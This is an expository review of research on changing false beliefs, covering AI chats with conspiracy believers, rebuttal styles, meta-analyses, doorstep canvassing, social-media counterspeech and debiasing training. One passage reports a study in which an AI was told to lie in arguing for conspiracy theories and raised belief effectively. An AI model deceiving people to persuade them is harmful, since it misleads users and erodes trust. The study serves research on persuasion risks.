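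The AI mostly used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. It acknowledged the emotions behind the belief, and in 91% of its first messages it asked participants to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of the 11 September attacks and the emergency workers. In 19%, it mentioned how the theory itself might burden the believer or hurt those people. This approach is closer to an appeal for compassion than to an explanation of the belief by cognitive bias.

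Explaining a belief by cognitive bias might even have broken the experiment's rules, since it gives a person a reason to doubt the belief and the researchers had excluded reasons. The experiment therefore shows that sympathy and stories are a poor substitute for evidence, but it doesn't show how well a bias explanation would work.

In the versions that worked, the AI did say something about good reasoning. About 3% of the claims that Costello and colleagues extracted from all its messages concerned what should count as evidence. For example, it told one person that mistrust of billionaires is not evidence, and that having a motive or the ability to do something doesn't show that someone did it. The AI gave these small lessons in reasoning together with many specific facts, so nobody can tell whether the lessons contributed anything.

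To find out, the researchers could add two versions. In one, the AI would explain how people come to see conspiracies that don't exist, without disputing the factual claims in the person's theory. In the other, it would give both that explanation and the evidence against the theory. If the second version did no better than evidence alone, explaining the bias would not be needed to persuade people, though it might still help them with their next mistake.

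### Could a human being do the same?

The man's friend isn't an AI, so he could not expect the same success if people changed their minds because they regarded the machine as neutral. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this with 955 people who held either a conspiracy belief or another poorly supported belief. They told some participants that they would be talking to an AI and others that it would be a human expert, though an AI wrote all the messages. They also varied whether it used a human-like conversational tone. Beliefs weakened in every group, and neither the stated identity nor the tone made a significant difference.

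When Costello and colleagues combined three experiments, conversations with AI had a larger effect on people who trusted AI more, but those with low trust still lowered their ratings by about 11 points more than the comparison group.

A single message had most of the effect of a full conversation in the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, which involved 903 people and the newer model GPT-5.2. The conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, and a single message that answered the person's reasons lowered it by 11.8. After allowing for the small fall in the comparison group, the message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect.

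These results are encouraging for the friend, but participants had no history with the supposed human expert and no reason to worry that he would bring up the subject the next time they met. The messages also drew on far more knowledge than one person has. No one could prepare for the thousands of conspiracy theories people hold and their different reasons for holding them, but the friend only has to prepare for one remedy and the four colds the man has already told him about.

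The approach can also work while a conspiracy theory is still new. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold* describes an experiment conducted with 789 American adults in the days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in theories that were still emerging. Arguing from evidence is harder in the first days after an event, because people know less about it.

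### Facts that persuade and facts that are true

Two 2025 studies cited by Costello and colleagues found much the same in politics. Hackenburg and colleagues compared strategies for persuading people about British political issues, and found that an AI was most persuasive when told to use a lot of facts and evidence. Lin and colleagues used AI to canvass voters during national elections in Canada and Poland, and found that it was far less persuasive when they prevented it from making factual claims.

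But people respond to what looks like evidence, whether or not it is true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to discuss with an AI a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the AI to argue against the theory with some participants and for it with others, and allowed it to lie. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and arguing against the theory was not consistently more effective. Participants rated the AI as more informative and collaborative when it argued for the theory.

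Truth had some advantages. People were more likely to change their minds by a large amount when the AI argued against a conspiracy theory than when it argued for one, and a later correction could undo the effect of the false arguments. When the researchers told the AI to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

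These participants were unsure to begin with, so they may have been easier to mislead than firm believers are to correct. Still, the results weaken the inference that people in the successful conversations gave up false beliefs because they could tell good arguments from bad ones. Someone who has learned only that the cold remedy failed in trials could believe the next advertisement that quotes invented trials. A lesson about reasoning might protect him, if he remembered to apply it.

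### Explaining what is wrong with the argument

In six online experiments with 1,773 people, Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch (2019) studied how to answer someone who denies scientific findings in a public discussion, mostly about vaccination. They compared topic rebuttals, which give the facts about the subject, with technique rebuttals, which point out the misleading method the denier is using. A speaker can use either kind without saying anything about the listener's mind.

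If a speaker says that nobody should accept a vaccine until it is completely safe, a topic rebuttal would describe the vaccine's good safety record. A technique rebuttal would point out that the speaker is demanding the impossible, because no medical product, not even aspirin, is completely safe.

Hearing the denier made audiences less favourable to vaccination. Both kinds of rebuttal reduced this effect, and Schmid and Betsch found no evidence that using both worked better than using one. The rebuttals did not backfire, even among groups more inclined to agree with the denier.

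Technique rebuttal comes closest in these experiments to explaining an error without blaming the person who might make it. The listener learns why a bad argument seems convincing. The friend might say, "The advert only shows customers who got better. You could make the same advert for any cold cure, because colds go away." This teaches the same point as a lesson about confirmation bias, but it puts the fault in the advertisement.

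Unlike a bias explanation, a technique rebuttal usually suggests that somebody else is misleading the listener, which may be why it is easy to accept. The man who worked out his theory from his own four colds has nobody else to blame. The participants had also just heard the denier's argument, whereas the man has believed in his remedy for some time. Like other debunking arguments, a technique rebuttal only removes support for the belief, so it needs facts behind it if the man is to give up the remedy entirely.

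Some evidence also suggests that people can weaken their own beliefs without hearing new facts. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* describes a chatbot that asked conspiracy believers to reflect on what made them uncertain. They became less convinced, and so did people who did a reflection exercise without the chatbot. The chatbot's approach resembles the sympathetic questions that Tavris recommends. The result is consistent with the finding that evidence matters, since people who think about their doubts may recall evidence they had set aside, but it means the speaker doesn't always have to supply that evidence.

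### Averages across many studies

Stasielowicz's meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, combined 273 effects from 56 samples with 27,996 people in all. On average, attempts to reduce conspiracy beliefs had a small effect (g = 0.16), but the results varied widely. Stasielowicz said in PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* that some attempts worked quite well, while others barely changed beliefs or even seemed to strengthen them.

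Attempts could have effects above 0.3 when they combined several recommended features, such as checking the facts of a conspiracy claim, addressing the particular belief and measuring belief with more than one question. That fits the AI experiments, in which the AI checked facts and addressed the particular belief. However, 82% of the studies were at high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in how researchers ran or reported them could have distorted the results. Stasielowicz found that studies at higher risk did not report systematically different effects, but so few studies were sound that this offers limited reassurance.

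The average of 0.16 is much smaller than the effect sizes of 0.79 and 1.15 that Costello and colleagues reported in 2024. Part of the gap arises because earlier researchers often presented arguments against a theory to people who might never have believed it, and such people have little belief to lose.

Another part comes from how the effect size is calculated. The AI experiments included only people who rated their theory at 50 or above, which makes the spread of scores smaller and the effect size larger. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, the conversation lowered belief by about 13 points compared with the unrelated chat. Dividing by the spread before the conversation, about 15 points, gives an effect size of 0.88. Dividing instead by 24.6, the spread of ratings after the standard conversation in the first experiment, gives only about 0.5. The change in points is the same either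 way and is easier to interpret. Most people ended up less sure of their theory but still thought it more likely true than false. Of those in the full conversation who had begun above 50, 23% ended below it.

Researchers disagree about whether correcting false claims about science works. Chan and Albarracín (2023) combined 245 effects and concluded that attempts to correct such claims were, on average, not successful (d = 0.11, which could be due to chance). *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) argues that this result came from averaging two different kinds of effect.

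Suppose, for example, that people who have never heard a false claim rate their belief in it at 30 out of 100, people who hear it rate theirs at 60, and people who hear it followed by a correction rate theirs at 40. The correction has lowered belief by 20 points, but belief is still 10 points higher than if nobody had made the claim. Both figures are useful, but they measure different things. If a researcher averaged them as +20 and −10, the result would be +5, and an effective correction would look almost useless.

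*Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026) gives Chan and Albarracín's reasons for combining the two kinds of effect. Hu, Lu and Yang repeated the original calculations in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)* and got the same main results. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't answer Butler and colleagues, who object to what was included in it. Someone deciding whether to correct a friend needs to compare correcting him with saying nothing, because the friend has already heard the claim. An average that also includes the damage remaining after a correction makes correction look less worthwhile than it is.

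An older meta-analysis found that a detailed message with new information persuades people better than just labelling a claim as wrong, according to the Association for Psychological Science article *Counterarguments Are Critical to Debunking Misinformation*. The article also recommends getting the audience to help work out a new account of what happened. The man with the remedy needs such an account, because if the herb did nothing, he will want to know why he got better four times. His friend could ask him how long his colds lasted before he started taking it.

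## Field experiments in conversations, campaigns and social media

Field experiments include people who lose patience and stop listening. People who join an online experiment have agreed to read what the researchers show them, but a voter can shut the door on a canvasser, and a Twitter user can ignore a reply or block its sender. Most field experiments also measure how the person who received the message responds, whereas participants in the raw-milk experiment watched strangers correct someone else. This makes field experiments a harder test of persuasion, but canvassers and campaigners do many things at once, so the effect of any one of them is difficult to isolate.

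### Ten minutes on the doorstep

In deep canvassing, campaigners hold long conversations with voters, listen without judging them and exchange personal stories. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, tested the method in Miami. The county had recently banned discrimination against transgender people, and two gay and transgender rights organisations feared a backlash. Their canvassers followed these steps:

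1. They knocked unannounced, told the voter that the law might come up for a vote and asked for the voter's opinion.
2. They showed a video with arguments on both sides and explained what "transgender" means. Canvassers who were transgender mentioned it.
3. They asked the voter to describe a time when other people had judged him or her for being different.
4. They encouraged the voter to see how this experience resembled those of transgender people.
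5. They asked whether the conversation had changed the voter's mind, and how.

The conversation took about ten minutes. The researchers had recruited 1,825 voters for what looked like an unrelated series of online surveys, then randomly assigned half to this conversation and half to one about recycling. The canvassers reached 501 people across the two groups.

The conversation warmed voters' feelings towards transgender people by about 10 points on a survey scale called a feeling thermometer. For comparison, Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians warmed by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. Voters who had the conversation were still more accepting three months later. They also supported the law more, by 0.36 points on a scale from −3 to 3, though only once the survey explained the word "transgender". An advertisement attacking such laws lowered support in both groups, but the gap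 between them remained.

These results mattered more than usual because *Science* had published similar findings about canvassing on gay marriage in 2014, then retracted them after the first author admitted falsifying details of the study. Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016) reports that Broockman and Kalla had discovered the problems while trying to repeat the work.

Broockman and Kalla's own experiment did not establish why the conversations worked, because voters had learned a new word, watched a video, told a story and met a friendly stranger. They expected that imagining another person's point of view was the cause, but said they couldn't be certain.

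### Conversations with and without stories

Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, compared canvassing conversations with and without an exchange of stories. In 2018, canvassers in Tennessee and California talked to voters about unauthorised immigrants. In the full version, they told a story about an immigrant they knew, or about themselves if they were immigrants, and asked about a time when someone had shown the voter compassion. They expressed interest in whatever the voter said and did not criticise hostile remarks. They then corrected common misconceptions and argued for policies that would help immigrants. The shorter version left out the exchange of stories but kept the corrections and arguments. A third group of voters had a brief chat about something else.

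Two more experiments were about transgender people. One tested whether a video of a transgender woman's story could replace the stories that voters and canvassers told each other, and the other moved the conversation to the phone. The table also includes the Miami experiment. The number of people reached covers every group in an experiment, including those who talked about something unrelated.

| Conversation | People reached | Average length | Effect size (d) | Last survey |
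|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | 501 | 10 minutes | 0.16 | 3 months |
| Immigrants: stories and arguments | 2,374 | 11 minutes | 0.08 | about 4.5 months |
| Immigrants: arguments only | same experiment | 5 minutes | 0.02 | about 4.5 months |
| Transgender people: personal stories and video | 1,858 | 10.5 minutes | 0.08 | 1 month |
| Transgender people: video story only | same experiment | 7.7 minutes | 0.08 | 1 month |
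| Transgender people: personal stories by telephone | 2,637 | 6.6 minutes | 0.04 | 1 month |

The effect sizes are averages across the follow-up surveys and include people who ended the conversation early. The arguments alone had no detectable effect, and the difference between their effect and that of the full version was statistically significant.

An effect of 0.08 is small. The full conversation raised the average share of pro-immigrant policies that people strongly supported from 29% to 33%. A hundred conversations, or about 18 hours of talking, would therefore produce roughly four more strong supporters of a typical policy. Kalla and Broockman point out that many other doorstep campaigns have had no measurable effect. But they also cite an experiment in which canvassing on abortion failed to persuade voters. The people they studied on immigration may also have been unusually cooperative,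 since fewer than 4% of the voters invited had completed the first survey.

In the AI conversations with conspiracy believers, by contrast, facts worked well and stories did little. The most likely explanation is that the beliefs were different. Whether a government staged an attack is a question of fact, and good evidence can largely settle it. People's feelings towards immigrants, and their views on giving them legal status, depend partly on values and partly on whom they imagine when they hear the word "immigrant", and a story can change whom they imagine. Like a conspiracy theory, the man's belief that a herb cures colds is mainly about facts, so his friend shouldn't conclude from the canvassing trials that he can leave out the evidence.

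The experiment didn't test Kalla and Broockman's reason for expecting the method to work, which was that it avoids threatening people's self-image. People recommend bias explanations for the same reason. Kalla and Broockman contrast the method with Hillary Clinton's description of many Trump supporters as a "basket of deplorables", which Trump's campaign repeated in its own advertisements. Nobody in either version of the experiment condemned the voter, so the difference between 0.08 and 0.02 can't be the effect of leaving out blame. Canvassers in the successful version also didn't explain anyone's bias.

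The extra six minutes might also have helped. Kalla and Broockman reply that the longer conversation about transgender people did no better than the video alone, although that comparison was too imprecise to rule out a meaningful difference. The video's success suggests that voters don't need to tell a story of their own. Kalla and Broockman's *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (2023) separated three uses of stories and found support for "perspective-getting", hearing about the experiences of someone in the other group. This suggests that people are persuaded partly by what they learn about the group, and not only by how gently the canvasser treats them.

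*Listen for a change?* notes that scholars and campaigners widely believe listening makes persuasion easier, but that surprisingly few studies have tested this directly. It adds that researchers have paid too little attention to reasons why listening might not help.

Avoiding judgement may also have a drawback. Kalla and Broockman note that earlier field experiments reduced discriminatory behaviour, without changing attitudes, by telling people that others disapprove of it. Making prejudice embarrassing may therefore restrain people's conduct while also making them less willing to discuss their views honestly with a canvasser.

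### Public corrections on social media

Corrections on social media are usually public. Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021), in *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, studied 2,000 Twitter users who had shared one of 11 false political articles. They replied to these users from automated accounts that looked like ordinary people's. A typical reply began, "I'm uncertain about this article — it might not be true", and linked to a fact-check on Snopes.

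The correction was polite and blamed nobody, yet over the next 24 hours the news sources users retweeted were about 1% lower in quality and over 1% more partisan, and the language of their retweets was about 3% more toxic. The posts they wrote themselves did not get worse. One of the researchers, David Rand, told MIT News in *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?* that people spend little time deciding what to retweet, and that a public correction may shift their attention from accuracy to feelings such as embarrassment. Dislike of the other party probably wasn't the reason, because the effects were slightly larger when the correction came from an account on the user's own side.

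Mosleh and colleagues looked at what people shared after being corrected, mostly on other subjects, so this is not evidence of a backfire effect. A user might have accepted the correction and still retweeted something nasty an hour later. The changes were small and lasted at least a day, but the experiment doesn't show whether they lasted a month.

Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*. They studied Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users write corrections and the site displays those that people with differing viewpoints find helpful. They tracked 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note. For comparison, they used similar posts with notes that the site hadn't displayed.

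On average, the notes made no detectable difference to how much people posted or how many misleading posts they wrote. After a first note, the number of posts changed by an estimated −0.1% (margin of error −2.7% to +2.6%). But the quarter of accounts that had been posting the most misleading material posted 10.2% more afterwards. They may also have written more misleading posts, though the evidence for this is weaker.

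These findings are more consistent with the 2021 experiment than they first appear, because Chuai and colleagues left out retweets, the only posts that got worse in that study. The researchers did not randomize which notes were displayed, so posts with visible notes may have differed from the others in ways that matching did not account for. Earlier research has also found that the notes reduce the spread of misleading posts and lead more authors to delete them, so a correction can protect other readers even if the person corrected does not change.

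The man with the cold remedy has an easier time than these users because his friend can correct him in private. Their friendship should help too. *Angry but Accurate* (2026) cites research in which people were far more likely to accept a correction from someone they had a social tie with than from a stranger.

### Empathy, warnings and disapproval

Other researchers have replied to people who post racist messages. Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021), in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, randomly assigned 1,350 Twitter users to receive no reply or one of three kinds:

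- Empathy: a message about the people whom the post hurts, such as "For African Americans, it really hurts to see people use language like this".
- Warning: a reminder that the user's friends and family can see the post.
- Humour: a funny picture of an animal with a caption such as "Please stop tweeting".

Only empathy had consistent effects. It made users 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the racist post, and over four weeks they sent an average of 1.3 fewer such posts. But they also sent about 92 fewer posts overall, and the share that were racist did not fall significantly. Some of them may have spent less time on Twitter. Once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested, even the effect on deletion was only borderline significant.

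Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, followed this up with the senders of 2,102 racist or xenophobic posts. They tested three kinds of message meant to help senders see the target group's point of view: asking the sender to imagine it, comparing it with the sender's own experience of attacks online, and describing how members of the group feel. A fourth message only expressed disapproval. Senders deleted 5.1% of the posts that received no reply, 6.6% of those that met with disapproval and 8.7% of those that received a perspective message.

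The perspective messages did significantly better than silence, but none did significantly better than disapproval. They also had no clear effect on the share of racist posts people wrote over the next four weeks. Of the 418 replies from senders, 13 were apologetic, while 180 repeated the racist message or attacked the person who had objected. No kind of message clearly provoked more attacks than the others.

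Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, found nearly the opposite with 2,664 users. They compared empathetic replies with warnings, and prewritten replies with ones that an AI model tailored to each post. Users who received no reply wrote an average of nine hateful posts over the next two weeks, and those who received a prewritten warning wrote about one fewer. Empathy seemed to make users less likely to delete the original post. The table shows how much each kind of reply in the three studies changed the percentage of users who deleted their post.

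| Study | Empathy or perspective | Warning or disapproval |
|---|---|---|
| Hangartner and colleagues | +8.4 points | no clear effect |
| Gennaro and colleagues | +3.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Bär and colleagues, prewritten | −3.2 points | +0.6 points |
| Bär and colleagues, written by AI | −3.4 points | −1.9 points |

Bär and colleagues modelled their prewritten messages on Hangartner's, so the wording is unlikely to explain the whole difference. They suggest that by 2024 the site had become more hostile and users had less to fear from behaving badly. Chance may also have played a part, because few people delete a post for any reason. The effect of empathy in the 2021 experiment amounts to about 22 people out of 259, and the 3.2-point fall in the 2024 experiment amounts to about 17 out of roughly 530.

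None of these replies excused the user. "It really hurts to see people use language like this" is a criticism, though it focuses on the victims rather than the user's character. Disapproval comes closest to moral condemnation, and in Gennaro's study, the best comparison available, it did a little worse or no worse. This gives only weak support to the advice against scolding.

Users can also delete a post without changing their minds. Gennaro and colleagues point out that users may be persuaded, or may only notice that others disapprove. Posts that received a perspective message got fewer likes, which could discourage the users who wrote them, but part of this drop arose because the researchers counted deleted posts as having no likes.

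*Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, a study of more than 130,000 German Twitter discussions, reports that the least hate followed when people stated their opinions plainly and without insults, even if they offered no facts. The study did not assign replies at random, so people may have chosen to speak plainly in discussions that were already calmer.

### Agreeing too much

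A campaign in Israel used paradoxical thinking rather than correcting people or sympathising with them. In this method, the campaigner accepts what people already believe about a conflict and exaggerates it until they find the conclusion senseless. Bownds (2016), in *Paradoxical thinking intervention can moderate attitudes in violent times*, compares it to the debating technique of reducing an argument to absurdity. One slogan was "For the heroes, we probably need the conflict". Someone proud of the country's soldiers may agree with the sentiment but recoil from the idea of prolonging a war to produce more heroes.

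*Moderating attitudes in times of violence through paradoxical thinking intervention* (2016) reports on a six-week campaign in a largely right-wing and religious city of about 25,000 people, during a wave of violence. Hawkish residents who saw the campaign expressed less support for aggressive policies, and more for conciliatory ones, than hawks in a comparison group. An earlier field study by Hameiri, Porat and colleagues, *Paradoxical thinking as a new avenue of intervention to promote peace*, also found more conciliatory attitudes after a long campaign of this kind.

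A citywide campaign is realistic, but its effects are harder to isolate. The comparison group lived elsewhere, so a local event during those six weeks could have affected only one group. A later laboratory study, *The paradoxical brain*, casts some doubt on the method. Hawkish Israeli Jews listened to accounts of the conflict while researchers recorded their brain activity. The paradoxical messages changed their brain responses but not their reported attitudes.

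In the cold remedy example, the friend could say, "If it's that good, the hospital should be giving it to everyone with pneumonia." The man might laugh and start to wonder how much four colds can prove, or he might hear it as mockery. The campaign avoided contradicting people, but no other part of the city received the same arguments stated directly, so nobody tested whether that was why it worked.

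### The trial that is missing

None of these field trials used a bias explanation as its message. A less well-known trial may have, but the closest attempts have been survey experiments, such as those that gave Israelis a text about naive realism. *The Informative Process Model as a New Intervention for Attitude Change* describes another, with 502 Israeli Jews. They read that in a long conflict it is normal, and even necessary, for people to justify their own side's goals and deny the other side's legitimacy, but that these beliefs stand in the way of peace. This excuses the beliefs by explaining how they arise, much as the advice recommends. But participants read it in an online survey they were paid to take.

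Canvassers could test the advice directly. All of them would tell the same stories and make the same arguments, but a randomly chosen half would also say something like "We all tend to judge a whole group by the one person we saw on the news." To measure the effect of blame, a third group would need to tell voters that their views were shameful. Few campaigns would agree to this, which may be why field researchers have compared kind messages with one another, or with no message, much more often than with condemnation.

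Such a trial would also have to be very large. The stories in the immigration experiment added 0.06 to the effect size, and the researchers needed 217,600 invitations and 2,374 answered doors to detect it. If a sentence about bias added a third as much, the trial would need about nine times as many people to detect it as clearly, or nearly two million invitations and more than 21,000 answered doors.

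## Trials of training meant to reduce bias

Debiasing training teaches people about biases through examples and practice. Trials of it are the most direct test of the claim that people who know about a bias become less prone to it. If the sentence or two that a friend or canvasser has time for can help, a course should help more.

### The average effect

Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, collected 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students. In the 41 trials in the main comparison, training made students slightly less likely to show a bias (g = 0.26, margin of error 0.14 to 0.39).

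With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen trained student would do better than a randomly chosen untrained one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the training had no effect. If 50 out of 100 untrained students fell for a trick question, about 40 out of 100 trained students would fall for it, or between 35 and 44 allowing for the margin of error.

People in Almería read the paragraph about naive realism in under a minute, and it had an effect of 0.23 on their acceptance of cultural differences. Saying that one accepts Moroccan customs is much easier than avoiding an error on a test, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, they don't suggest that a course achieves many times as much as a paragraph.

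The true effect may also be smaller than 0.26. All 54 trials had an unclear or high risk of bias, and Swaryandini and colleagues saw some risk that researchers had published successes more readily than failures. They conclude that training can reduce bias on the tasks it targets, but that nobody yet knows whether it improves decisions outside the classroom.

Training reduced some biases more easily than others. The University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025) describes overconfidence as relatively easy to shift. Students found it harder to stop judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. In *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, a blog post about the review, two of the researchers write that confirmation bias "proved almost impossible to budge through education". Students could understand it and still look for evidence that suited them. This is discouraging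 for the friend, who would most naturally mention confirmation bias to the man with the cold remedy.

The blog post also reports that games worked better than lectures, and that students learned most when they made decisions and immediately found out where they had gone wrong. The researchers are more cautious in the journal article, where they say more research is needed to identify the best teaching methods.

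### Explanation, instructions and practice

Telling people to be fair achieves little. Taber and Lodge repeatedly told students to be fair, but the students still favoured their own side. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the experiment in which students who supported or opposed the death penalty read two conflicting studies. They asked some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, which made no difference. They told others to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. These students no longer favoured the study that agreed with them, and their views did not move further apart.

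*Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) notes that this strategy, known as considering the opposite, has also reduced various other biases. It requires no theory of bias. The students only had to answer a question about the study and, unlike Frantz's participants, didn't need to know that they were biased or by how much.

In 2007, Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler instead taught people about the introspection illusion, the undue trust in looking inward for one's own biases. People who learned about it stopped claiming to be less biased than their peers, but those who weren't taught about it didn't. The lesson seems to have worked where simply telling Stanford students that a bias was common had mostly failed, perhaps because it discredited the introspection people rely on to judge themselves unbiased. But people can admit to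 a bias without overcoming it. The man, for example, might agree that he could be forgetting his slow colds and still not remember them.

Korteling and colleagues describe an experiment by Aczel and colleagues that comes close to testing whether knowing about biases is enough to reduce them. One course taught people about various biases and how to avoid them. Another taught them to recognise the same kind of problem in different situations. Four weeks later, only the second course had an effect, and only on a combined score for four statistical errors, such as ignoring the size of a sample.

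Games give people much more practice. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested two games and two videos, each covering three biases, in a project funded by a US intelligence research agency. The videos lasted about 30 minutes and explained the biases, with examples and advice. The games took about an hour and led players into making biased decisions. At the end of each level, players learned how biased they had been and what they could have done differently, and tried some practice problems. The table shows the smallest reduction in bias that each kind of training produced.

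| Training | Immediately afterwards | Two to three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Game | 32% | 24% |
| Video | 19% | 19% |

These reductions are impressive for a single session, but everyone in the experiments either played a game or watched a training video, so the researchers couldn't tell how much people had improved merely by taking similar tests three times. Korteling and colleagues report that Rhodes and colleagues later included a group who watched an unrelated video, and that this group also became somewhat less biased, though not as much as the people who played the games.

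Feedback may not explain the games' advantage over the videos either, because the games also lasted twice as long and taught rules of logic and statistics. In experiments by Bessarabova and colleagues, players who received no explicit feedback reduced their bias blind spot as much as players who did. Lee and colleagues found that a game was no better than a slideshow lecture, and that only people who had both the game and the lecture kept their improvement after four weeks. But three teams in Korteling's review found that a game reduced confirmation bias while a training video on the same subject did not. Some kind of practice therefore probably matters, at least for confirmation bias, but the evidence doesn't show which part of a game reduces bias.

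### Whether training lasts and carries over

For training to be useful, its effects must last (retention) and carry over to different tasks or to daily life (transfer). Korteling and colleagues searched for studies that had tested either one. They counted retention only if researchers had measured bias at least two weeks after the training. They counted transfer only if researchers had observed people's behaviour in a realistic setting unlike the training, without letting them know that it was a test of bias. A new set of similar questions did not count as transfer, and neither did people's own reports that they now decided differently.

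Of 52 papers, 12 met these standards. All 12 tested retention and usually found some, but none followed people for longer than 12 weeks. Most covered the same few biases, chosen for their importance to intelligence analysts. Only one paper tested transfer.

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) reports a trial at HEC Paris, a business school. The school offered 318 graduate students a free session with one of Morewedge's games, in which players search for a missing neighbour. All but two signed up. The students also had to solve a business case in one of their ordinary courses, and nobody told them it was connected to the game. Some students happened to play the game before the case, and others were due to play it afterwards.

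The case put each student in charge of a motor-racing team that had to decide whether to enter a race. The story and the potential winnings favoured racing. A graph of the temperatures at which the team's engines had failed showed no pattern by itself. Only students who compared it with a second graph, of races without a failure, could see that the engine would almost certainly fail in that day's cold weather. The researchers modelled the case on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after launching in cold weather.

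Of the untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the trained ones. At that rate, training seven or eight students would prevent one bad decision. Students who had played the game six or seven weeks earlier did not show a significantly weaker effect than those who had played it within the previous 11 days.

One version of the paper gives the reduction as 29%, but the correct figure is 19%, as in the journal's abstract. Korteling and colleagues misread this 19% as the share of students who had transferred what they learned, and dismissed it as insubstantial. They make a better point in suggesting that the students may have learned only one trick, looking for evidence against a hypothesis, rather than how to overcome confirmation bias in general. That trick would still be worth teaching, because the students remembered it and used it in a different setting weeks later.

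A more important weakness is that the researchers did not assign students to the two groups at random. Keener students may have chosen earlier sessions, and the trained group did score slightly higher on a test of reflective thinking. Sellier and colleagues therefore compared only the 94 students who had played within three days before or after the case, who should have been more alike. The gap was larger among them, with 48% of the trained students choosing to race and 73% of the untrained ones. This makes it less likely that keenness explains the result, but a single trial without random assignment is still weak evidence that bias training works in daily life.

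A whole course may reduce bias more than an hour-long game. In *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026) compared undergraduate critical thinking classes with other philosophy classes. Among the 397 students, they found effects above 0.80 on four common errors, and the effects lasted at least 16 months. Two of the errors are relevant to the cold remedy. One is inferring causes from correlations. The other is forgetting that extreme conditions usually become milder by themselves, as when a man takes a herb on the worst day of his cold and feels better the next morning.

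This effect is about three times the average in the review by Swaryandini and colleagues, and it is the best evidence that longer teaching helps more. But if students chose their own classes, those who signed up for critical thinking may have been more ready to learn it.

### School lessons about useless remedies

The training most relevant to the man with the cold remedy comes from Spain, where psychologists have studied the illusion of causality behind beliefs like his. *Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) recommends scientific methods as the best safeguard, above all comparing how often people recover with and without a treatment.

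Martínez, Matute and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, turned this idea into a 90-minute school lesson, building on the class that Barberia and colleagues had tested in 2013. Instructors first gave teenagers a metal ring and falsely told them that it improved physical and mental performance. The students wore it while they solved a maze and played a memory game. Volunteers then tried a balance and a flexibility exercise, first without the ring and then, once they had warmed up, with it. Afterwards, 90% of the students in the main trial thought the ring worked at least a little.

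The instructors then revealed that the ring did nothing and explained how the tests had misled everyone. They used a supposed cold remedy to show why people need to know how many patients recover without treatment. The deception was meant to overcome the bias blind spot by letting students see themselves make the mistake.

The main trial took place in 40 schools with 1,668 students. The researchers randomly chose which classes had the lesson first and which began with a workshop on astronomy and space travel. Each student then played a doctor with 40 imaginary patients, decided which ones should get a new drug, and rated how well it worked. In one version, 75% of patients recovered with or without the drug. In the other, the drug raised recovery from 12.5% to 75%.

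Students who had taken the lesson rated the useless drug as less effective than the other students did (d = 0.48). They also tested it better, giving it to 53% of their patients, close to the 50% that allows the best comparison. The other students gave it to 66% and so saw fewer patients recover without it.

Six months later, the researchers returned to ten of the schools with a different task, about injections that might make evil aliens harmless. Students who had taken the lesson were still less prone to the illusion than students from other classes who hadn't (d = 0.27). The effect had shrunk by almost half, but it had carried over to a subject the lesson hadn't mentioned. MacFarlane's students, by contrast, had not applied what they read about multivitamins to a new drug.

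However, the alien task had the same structure as the medical one, and the researchers had told the students to find out whether the injection worked, an instruction that someone with a cold doesn't get. Martínez and colleagues also assigned whole classes to the lesson but analysed the students as if each had been assigned individually, which makes the results look more precise than they are.

The trial doesn't show whether the students came to believe less in pseudoscience, because the researchers didn't ask them. In a 2018 experiment that Martínez and colleagues cite, Barberia and colleagues gave undergraduates a short lesson that also weakened causal illusions, and measured their paranormal beliefs. Only some of those beliefs weakened, including belief in precognition, the supposed ability to foresee the future. A lesson about causes can therefore affect beliefs that people already hold,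 but this is only one experiment, and the effect may not extend to other beliefs, such as trust in cold remedies.

### Doubting true claims as well

A lesson could make people doubt useless drugs by making them doubt all drugs. Martínez and colleagues included the drug that worked to check for this. Students who had taken the lesson rated it 0.20 standard deviations lower than the others did, which was not a significant difference. The lesson may have made them a little more suspicious of the working drug, but much less than of the useless one.

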